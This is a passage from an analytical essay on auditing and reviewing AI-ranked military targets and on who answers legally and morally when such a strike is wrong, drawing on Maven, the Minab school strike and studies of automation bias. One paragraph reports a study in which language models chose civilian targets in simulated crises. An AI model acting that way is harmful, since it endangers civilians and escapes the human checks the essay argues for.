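An audit can find errors that supervisors didn't think of when they designed the drills. Software picks approvals at random, and an auditor who doesn't know the first reviewer's reasons examines each one again with fresh evidence. The choice has to be random because auditors who pick odd-looking folders will find more mistakes but can't work out how common mistakes are.

If auditors check a random sample of 300 approvals and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. At that rate, a sample of this size would contain no errors about 5 per cent of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is 0.049). At the Iran campaign's average of 342 targets a day, a 1 per cent error rate would mean three or four wrong targets a day and about 130 over the 38 days. This is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the true number could be zero.

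The usual shortcut for calculating the limit is to divide three by the number of clean audits. A limit of 0.1 per cent would therefore require 3,000 audits without an error, or 6,000 hours of work at two hours each. If approvals came at the Iran pace and auditors checked one in ten, they would need about nine days to complete 300 audits, so a short campaign could end before they had a precise estimate of its error rate.

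Auditors also miss errors. If they catch only 60 per cent of them and find none in a sample of 300, the true error rate could still be about 1.7 per cent, or nearly six wrong targets a day.

Auditors who sample only approvals can't find what the machine failed to flag, so they should also check some scenes in which it marked nothing. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of American food-aid payments, a very different field, and its results support this. When the AI flagged only 60 per cent of the errors it could have detected, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to their target, while adding ordinary review of other cases brought 25. With perfect flagging, the figures were 21 and 27. The combined approach depended less on the AI because people could find errors it hadn't flagged.

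### Why the truth about a struck target may never come out

An audit after a strike is harder, because the strike may have destroyed the evidence. A satellite image of a collapsed roof confirms that the weapon hit the building, but doesn't show who was using the building that morning. The site may be in enemy territory, the people who knew may have died or left, and each side has reasons to describe the victims in the way that suits it.

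The Pentagon also has fewer people to carry out investigations. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that its civilian-harm programme, which began in 2022 and called for closer mapping of where civilians were, ended in 2025. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm has shrunk from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) adds that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm.

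Supervisors therefore need to record "unknown" as a result. Suppose they investigate 300 strikes, confirm that 240 hit the right target, find no wrong targets and can't resolve the other 60. The error rate in the sample could be anything from zero to 20 per cent. If they drop the 60, they will report an error rate of zero, even though the unresolved cases probably differ from the resolved ones.

A supervisor can usually judge whether the evidence available at the time justified the approval. This is also a fairer test of the reviewer than whether the target turned out to be correct, because a reviewer can check three independent sources and still be wrong, or click without looking and be right by luck. Auditing the decision before the strike is better still, because an auditor who finds a mistake can stop the strike.

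### Judging before the machine does

Commanders could build some of the checking into the review process by having reviewers look at the image and choose "launcher", "other vehicle" or "can't tell" before they see the machine's label. This reduces the label's influence on their judgment, and it gives supervisors a record of how often reviewers changed their answers after seeing it.

Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) tested a related idea in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, with 90 people in each of two phases. Participants played the commander of a craft orbiting Mars and decided whether a probe should land. The AI assessed every landing path correctly in one phase and 60 per cent of them correctly in the other. Some participants first studied the satellites, dust storms and entry angle, while others went straight to the proposed path.

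Participants who saw the context first made better judgements before and after seeing the AI's assessment. They were also better at recognising where the AI failed, and their trust matched its accuracy more closely. But all participants recorded their own assessment before seeing the AI's, so the experiment is better evidence for showing context early than for having users record their own answer first. Participants also had no time limit, but target reviewers may have one.

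*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that provides better evidence for having users decide before they see the AI's advice. People in the experiment had to decide first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. These steps reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but users gave the lowest ratings to the steps that worked best. A commander who chooses between screen designs by asking users which they prefer could easily pick the less safe one.

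Such steps work less well with text. In Ashktorab and colleagues' own study, 34 people each completed eight writing tasks with a language model that sometimes invented facts, and steps meant to make them think didn't reliably offset the damage from those inventions. Some people wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's text, even when the two conflicted. An analyst could do the same in an intelligence summary, writing "civilian lorry" and then pasting in a machine-drafted sentence about rocket transport. A form that requires one answer would make the conflict harder to ignore.

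### Data age, uncertainty and explanations

Every fact in a folder needs its own date, because a folder that someone updated yesterday can contain a label from ten years ago. Uncertainty is more useful to a reviewer in a concrete form, such as "right in 70 of the last 100 detections in snow" instead of "launcher, 90%".

Since the Minab school strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff must also do more to refresh planned targets before a strike.

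These changes are sensible but have two weaknesses. Maven can't correct the military's official databases, so a wrong record can come back until a person fixes it. And staff reportedly ignored warnings about old data before Minab, so adding more warnings may not be enough. Commanders can test this with a drill that plants outdated records, some flagged and some not. If reviewers miss more of the unflagged ones than they did under the old system, they have started to treat unflagged records as cleared.

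The evidence is mixed on whether explaining the AI's output also helps reviewers do better. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked 57 people to check an AI's verdicts on possible cyberattacks against drones. The AI was wrong on six of 20 alerts. One group saw only the verdicts, another could open a dashboard of explanations, and another could question a chatbot that drew on the same explanations.

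| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Explanations improved accuracy overall, mostly because people accepted more of the AI's correct verdicts, but they also made people much more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time, so someone who accepted every verdict would have scored about as well as the chatbot group. That group agreed with 89 per cent of verdicts, which means its members accepted an average of nearly four of the six wrong ones, at minimum. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made it easier to accept the advice without checking the underlying data.

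Arguments against an AI's answer may work better when users trust the AI too much. Srinivasan and Thomason gave users reasons why the AI might be wrong when their trust was high and reasons in its favour when their trust was low. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 per cent. The researchers couldn't infer trust well from behaviour alone, so users had to report it after each case, which a targeting cell is unlikely to do 300 times a day.

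Clearer displays don't guarantee better checking either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people checking an AI agent's work missed small but important errors in a long record of its steps. A redesigned display, which set out the task's requirements and the AI's assumptions, helped them find errors faster. It also made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. Across the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, attempts to improve people's reliance on AI helped in seven, hurt in five and had no clear effect in six. Commanders should therefore test a new display in a drill before they issue it.

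### Workload limits and second reviewers

A drill can also show how fast reviewers can work before they miss more errors. Suppose they catch 80 per cent of seeded errors with 20 minutes per folder, 79 per cent with ten and 50 per cent with five. The minimum should then be about ten minutes per folder. If ten reviewers spend 45 minutes of each hour on folders over an eight-hour shift, they can check 360 targets, or 180 if two people check each one. When more arrive, the commander can add reviewers, let the targets wait or accept a lighter check and sign for it. Without a set minimum, reviewers will quietly spend less time on every folder to keep up.

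An AI system's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it requires. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points when they worked alone. To reach the same reliability target of 76 per cent, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's cases and 29.6 per cent of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases.

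A second reviewer adds most when they can't see the first one's answer. Two blind reviews also let a supervisor estimate how many errors both people missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose each reviewer finds 60 wrong targets in the same 1,000 nominations, and 36 of these were found by both. The second reviewer therefore found 60 per cent of the errors that the first had found. If the second reviewer also found 60 per cent of all the errors, there are about 100 in total. The two reviewers found 84 between them, so both missed about 16.

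The method works only if the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. If 30 of the 100 errors come from a database that both trust, the estimate will be about 70. The remedy is to give the second reviewer a different source as well as a blank screen.

Supervisors need a log for most of these measures. It should record the reviewer's first answer, when the machine's label appeared, which sources the reviewer opened and for how long, what they changed and whether anyone overruled them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking for a written reason when people agree with the machine as well as when they disagree. This removes one incentive to approve, but reviewers can soon start pasting the same reason, such as "matches imagery", into every approval. It may be better for supervisors to ask for reasons on a random tenth of approvals and read them.

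### What if checking costs lives?

The main objection to all of this is that checking takes time, and a launcher that escapes during a check may go on to kill people. Suppose a cell receives 100 nominations of mobile launchers, of which five are wrong. A five-minute check catches four of the five errors, but six real launchers drive away before it is finished. Given those figures, a commander could reasonably decide to skip the check in an empty desert but require it beside a block of flats.

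O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that some former officials think people may be unable to keep up with these systems. If so, the objection is stronger for the fastest decisions, but that doesn't mean every decision has to be fast. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. More strikes per day justify the lost scrutiny only if they help win the war.

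Commanders can vary the scrutiny with the risk.

| Target | Time available | Reasonable minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Building on a list for years | Days or more | A new image, a recent independent source and two blind reviews |
| Launcher in open country | Minutes | One reviewer who watches the live feed and judges before seeing the label |
| Launcher near homes | Minutes | The same, plus a second person who looks only for civilians |

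Checking fixed targets would take less time than the objection suggests. An extra half-hour on each of the roughly 9,000 targets in Iran that weren't dynamic would have taken 4,500 hours, or about 118 hours a day over the 38 days. Fifteen people working eight-hour shifts could have done that, and the operation involved more than 50,000. They could also have done much of the work before the war. Trained analysts and fresh imagery may be scarcer than hours, so the checks would be harder to carry out than these figures suggest, but it would still be hard to describe this as a choice between checking and fighting.

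If scrutiny varies with risk, someone has to decide which targets are risky, and that decision can be wrong. The military's records listed the school in Minab as a Revolutionary Guard facility, so a rule that relied on those records could have given it only a light check. The level of scrutiny should depend on facts other than the target's label, such as the age of the record, the distance to the nearest homes and whether the target can move. Some of the random audits should cover targets that everyone considers safe to approve.

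## Who answers when a machine-ranked target proves wrong?

Even careful reviewers will approve some wrong targets. When one of those targets is struck, investigators have to decide who should answer for it. Usually more than one person should, as an invented case illustrates.

### One wrongful strike

An air force bombs a building that its records list as a barracks. The building had become a clinic three years earlier, and the strike kills 12 patients and nurses. The software had ranked it 40th on a list of 300 targets and labeled it "barracks, 94%".

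| Contributor | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier (the intelligence office that keeps the building records) | One analyst had noticed a new sign and entrance, but the note stayed in a separate system | Corrected the record or marked it as doubtful |
| Developer | The 94 per cent measured how closely the building's shape matched known barracks | Explained the number and displayed the label's date |
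| Tester | The tests covered building recognition but not outdated records | Tested outdated records too |
| Official who fielded the system | The test report mentioned this gap | Delayed the system, or required a new image for old records |
| Reviewer | Two databases agreed on the label, and each folder had four minutes | Asked for a new image and accepted the delay |
| Approver | The reviewer had confirmed the label | Asked how old the evidence was |
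| Senior commander | Staff had complained that they couldn't check 300 targets a day | Cut the number or added reviewers |
| State | Its offices held all of this information between them | Connected the two systems and paid people to update the records |

The analyst who saw the new sign had no say over the strike, and the approver who could have stopped it never heard about the sign. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) describes a "life-cycle" approach to human control, which considers everyone who shapes a system from research to retirement. This approach is useful here because it also considers the official, who could have prevented the same mistake with every old record in the database, while the approver could have prevented only this strike.

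The official's choice of software matters too. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three language models in 90 simulated crises. All three sometimes chose civilian targets, but Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. These models are now old and were off-the-shelf products, not military targeting software. Still, an official who saw such results and picked the worse product would find the decision hard to defend, and so would one who never asked for a test.

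### Criminal liability and the honest mistake

The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. The reviewer and the approver intended to bomb a barracks. Under the statute, a mistake of fact rules out criminal responsibility if it means the person lacked the required intent or knowledge. Their honest belief that the building was a barracks would therefore defeat this charge, even if a more careful person would have checked. The more absurd the belief, the less likely judges are to accept that it was honest.

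Attacking civilians is a crime under Additional Protocol I only if the attacker acted "wilfully". According to the Red Cross commentary on the treaty, this includes recklessness (seeing a serious risk of hitting civilians and attacking anyway) but not ordinary carelessness. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for the equivalent crime under the Rome Statute. The United States has ratified neither treaty and would normally try its own troops under its military code, which also punishes some negligence, such as negligent dereliction of duty.

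If the approver's screen had displayed a warning that the label was eleven years old, approving the strike anyway would have been closer to recklessness. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the approver saw a serious risk that this building was civilian. If 250 of the 300 folders had the same warning, the approver may have stopped paying attention to it.

The ignored warnings before the Minab strike raise the same issue. Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026) reports that two of CNN's sources said senior commanders hadn't wanted to delay the target lists much at the start of the war. If that is right, it weakens any defence of honest mistake, though much depends on what the warnings contained about this site and who read them. The UN mission applied a lower standard of proof in its war-crime finding than a conviction requires, and a prosecutor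 would still have to prove what a particular person knew or intended.

Automation bias makes prosecution harder, because an approver who trusts the machine too much sincerely believes its label, which supports a claim of honest mistake. Bode cites the legal scholars Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey on how cognitive biases can in practice leave more of a decision to the machine. Automation bias is a much weaker excuse for the organisation, because researchers have documented it for decades and commanders can train staff to resist it and test them for it.

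### Command responsibility and discipline

Under command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent or punish. If the reviewer and approver made an honest mistake, no subordinate committed a crime, so the doctrine doesn't apply to the senior commander, even though that commander set a pace that made checking almost impossible. A prosecutor could charge the commander for their own orders, but would face the same problem of proving intent or recklessness.

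The military can discipline people who haven't committed a crime. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep when her ship collides with another through negligence. She still loses her command, because the Navy expects captains to build crews that act responsibly without constant supervision. By that standard, the senior commander in the clinic case could lose their post for ignoring the complaints about workload. Discipline is therefore better suited to negligence than criminal law is. Its weakness is that superiors decide who deserves it, and they may prefer to discipline no one above the reviewer.

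In 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for another building and attacked it, killing 42 people. The American military accepted that some of its personnel had broken the law of war, but said this was not a war crime because nobody had meant to attack a hospital. It disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none. After a 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, the Pentagon punished nobody. Both strikes are precedents for how the United States treats a mistaken identification, though neither is known to have involved an AI-ranked target.

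### Why the state may still be responsible

A state is responsible under international law if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. This does not require proof of criminal intent unless the obligation itself does. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which the United States has ratified, makes a state responsible for everything members of its armed forces do. It also requires a state that violates the convention's rules to pay compensation "if the case demands".

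In the clinic case, the state had a duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. One of its offices already had a note about the new sign, and comparing two satellite images would have taken minutes. The state probably broke its duty, even though the failure was spread over several offices and nobody meant to hit a clinic. But a criminal court can't combine the analyst's knowledge with the approver's decision in order to convict either of them.

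A state doesn't necessarily break the law when its forces hit the wrong building. If the building was a clinic that had opened the day before, and no available source had revealed it, the state might have taken every feasible precaution. Lawyers disagree about whether such a reasonable mistake is a breach.

Victims' families can rarely hold a state responsible in court for a mistaken strike. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and American law bars most claims arising from combat. In 1996, eight years after the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

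### Can families sue the supplier?

Some of the Flight 655 families also sued companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected their claims against both the government and the companies. It held that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people whom American forces attack in combat. An American court would probably give the software supplier in the clinic case the same protection.

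A 1988 Supreme Court ruling gives contractors another defence. It protects them if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about and the government didn't. A developer who hid the meaning of the 94 per cent figure might lose this defence, though perhaps not the one from *Koohi*. The government can still demand a repair, withhold payment or end the contract, but none of these remedies compensates the families.

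### The accountability gap

Legal rules can leave everyone unpunished even if some of them deserve blame. Philosophers have also argued that sometimes nobody deserves it. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, trace the argument to an essay by Andreas Matthias, published in 2004. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People deserve blame only for things over which they have enough control.
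2. A machine that learns can behave in ways that its makers, owners and users can't predict or control.
3. The machine isn't a moral agent, so it makes no sense to blame the machine.
4. A learning machine can therefore cause harm for which nobody justly deserves blame.

Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons by imagining an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. In his view, holding the programmer or the commander responsible would be like holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Since a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths, he concluded that armies must not use such weapons.

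The obvious reply is that a person approves the strike with a system like Maven, whereas Sparrow's aircraft acts without approval. Filler argues that any accountability gap comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions rather than from the technology. He considers trusting an algorithm without question ethically the same as ordering fire on an unverified report. He adds that human decisions under stress have always been hard to explain, and that software can leave a better record of what people considered and rejected.

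This is convincing when the approver had a real chance to question the recommendation. But the first step of Matthias's argument applies to approvers too. An approver with two minutes, no date for the label and no way to find out what "94%" measures has little control over whether the strike is right. Bode warns that a person in this position can be "ornamental", creating a reassuring appearance of control without affecting the decision.

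Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for an automated system's failure that they had little power to prevent. The operator shields the system and the organisations behind it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Operators received much of the blame for both, although automation had shaped what they could see and do.

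Filler sees much the same danger, which he calls "moral car washing". Senior leaders who say they lacked knowledge, control or evidence can push accountability down the chain of command and reduce their own share.

An approver's share of the blame should depend on what they could have found out and changed. If the label's date was on the screen and they ignored it, they deserve a lot of blame. If the software never displayed the date, they deserve much less, and the official who accepted that design deserves more. In the clinic case, several people did something wrong, but no single fault seems serious enough to match 12 deaths. The difficulty is dividing the blame among people who are responsible, which is a different problem from the one Matthias described.

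Armed forces can make it easier to establish who answers for a wrong target by assigning duties before a strike, such as who keeps records current, who accepts a known gap in the tests and who limits the number of targets per reviewer. *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* (Johnson, 2026) proposes mandatory ways to override the system and context-specific training. These would give approvers more control, making it fairer to blame them.

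### Whom do people blame?

Kneer and Christen used a story based on Sparrow's to test how people assign blame. They analysed answers from 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In the story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and others that it was an autonomous AI system. They rated how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were, on scales from 1 to 7.

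Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong whether the pilot was an AI or a human. They held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human one, but still rated it above the middle of the scale on average. They held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending the human, a medium-sized difference in all three countries, but the general who sent the AI still received less blame than the human pilot did. The combined responsibility of general and pilot didn't differ significantly between the AI and human versions.

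Kneer and Christen worry that people's willingness to blame machines could let irresponsible users escape blame. Although they suggest at one point that working with an AI partly excuses the humans higher up, they found the opposite for the general. They also cite an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which superiors escaped punishment more easily after delegating a task to a machine than to a person, so the evidence on commanders is mixed.

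The story differs greatly from an honest mistake with an AI-ranked target, because its pilot commits an obvious war crime and nobody reviews or approves the attack. A closer test would use the clinic case, tell half the participants that the approver could see the label's date and the other half that the software hid it, and ask everyone to divide the blame among all the contributors. If participants blamed the approver just as much when the date was hidden, that would be direct evidence of a moral crumple zone.

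Belgian experiments led by Salatino measured how responsible cadets and officers felt for their own decisions, which can differ from how much blame others think they deserve. Kneer and Christen recommend a paper by Oimann and Salatino for relating such findings to the debate over who should be held responsible.

### What investigators need to preserve

The evidence can disappear soon after a strike. Once someone corrects the database and the developer retrains the software, nobody can reproduce the recommendation that the approver saw. Investigators therefore need a saved copy of the approver's screen, including its warnings, as well as the records of data, software versions and user actions that any audit requires.

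Software records provide only part of the evidence investigators need. In the clinic case, they would also need the test report, the complaints about workload and the commander's replies.

| What the records establish | Who has most to answer for |
|---|---|
| The approver saw a specific warning that the building might be a clinic and dismissed it | The approver, possibly for recklessness |
| The database held the label's date, but the screen left it out | The developer, and the official who accepted the design |
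| The reviewer had an hour and skipped a required check | The reviewer |
| The reviewer had four minutes after the commander refused to add staff | The senior commander |
| No office had any sign of the clinic, and staff made every feasible check | Perhaps nobody |

Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, a person's obligation to answer for the result. Good logs make it easier to hold someone accountable, but someone with authority still has to act on them. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the first two stages of damage assessment in Minab had established American responsibility within a week. Months later, military leaders had still not ordered the third stage, a standard review of the intelligence. Another of CNN's sources, quoted by Consortium News,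 said officials "knew within days how the mistake happened". If so, a lack of evidence about the basic error did not cause the delay.

### Who investigates now?

The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme had slightly fewer than 200 staff before Defense Secretary Hegseth cut it. By the start of the Iran war, around two dozen remained, some of them part-time, according to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Central Command had told Hegseth's staff in early 2025 that cuts would mean an "increased risk of target misidentification". It asked to keep all 16 of its specialists and said it needed at least nine, but ended up with one. (Other accounts give the original team as about ten.)

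The Pentagon's central office for this work, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. Officials told The Intercept that the remaining staff weren't allowed to investigate major incidents such as Minab (*Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, 2026). The center has developed an AI assistant that cut the time to produce civilian assessments by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. The assistant could help planners understand where civilians are, but it doesn't replace investigators who establish what went wrong.

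The work is also short of money. Congress provided $11.6 million for it in 2026, about a sixth of the $72.8 million the Pentagon once estimated it would need, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*.

In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026) reported that the Pentagon had fully met none of the programme's 11 objectives by the September 2025 deadline, although it had mostly completed seven by that February. Pentagon offices had also stopped funding a shared database of civilian harm due to begin operating in October 2025. Without such a database, it is harder to notice when the same kind of error has caused several strikes.

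The Inspector General warned that the Pentagon might be breaking its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, replied that it was complying because it had named a responsible official and the center still had full-time staff. The Inspector General didn't accept this, because the law also requires the official and the center to carry out certain tasks.

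The effect of the cuts was visible in May, when a senator asked Central Command's Admiral Cooper about public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran. He said his command hadn't looked into them. Five days later, he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend doing so and that only the Minab report matched an American strike. At about 20 incidents a day, they had little time to consult outside evidence on each. Cooper also said he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties from 13,629 munitions. With so few investigators, that figure is weak evidence of how many strikes harmed civilians.

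The Pentagon may restore part of the programme. In April Colby proposed 70 full-time staff, about 35 per cent of the old total, to handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims. His plan would let every regional command rebuild its team and would move the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff, which works more closely with all the services. ProPublica reported in August that the commanders Hegseth had consulted supported the plan, but no final decision appears to be public.

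### Discipline and payments

No public record indicates that the Pentagon has disciplined anyone for Minab or paid the families. In March, Human Rights Watch (2026) called on the Pentagon to publish its findings and "discipline or prosecute those responsible". In the Barisha case, the military rejected the survivor's claim.

The Pentagon has admitted responsibility more readily for strikes in Yemen, though it hasn't disclosed whether software ranked the targets. It accepts that American operations killed 153 civilians and injured 243 in 2025, compared with two killed and two injured in 2024. All the 2025 casualties came from three strikes in Yemen that April, according to Singh and Ali (2026). The Pentagon nevertheless told Congress that all its operations in 2025 followed the government's best practices for protecting civilians.

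Governments can make *ex gratia* payments, which compensate victims without admitting a legal duty to pay. The United States paid about $6,000 for each person killed in Kunduz. In its report covering 2025, the Pentagon judged such payments "not appropriate" for any of the victims in Yemen, according to Hiru News, a Sri Lankan outlet. As of February 2026, Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen.
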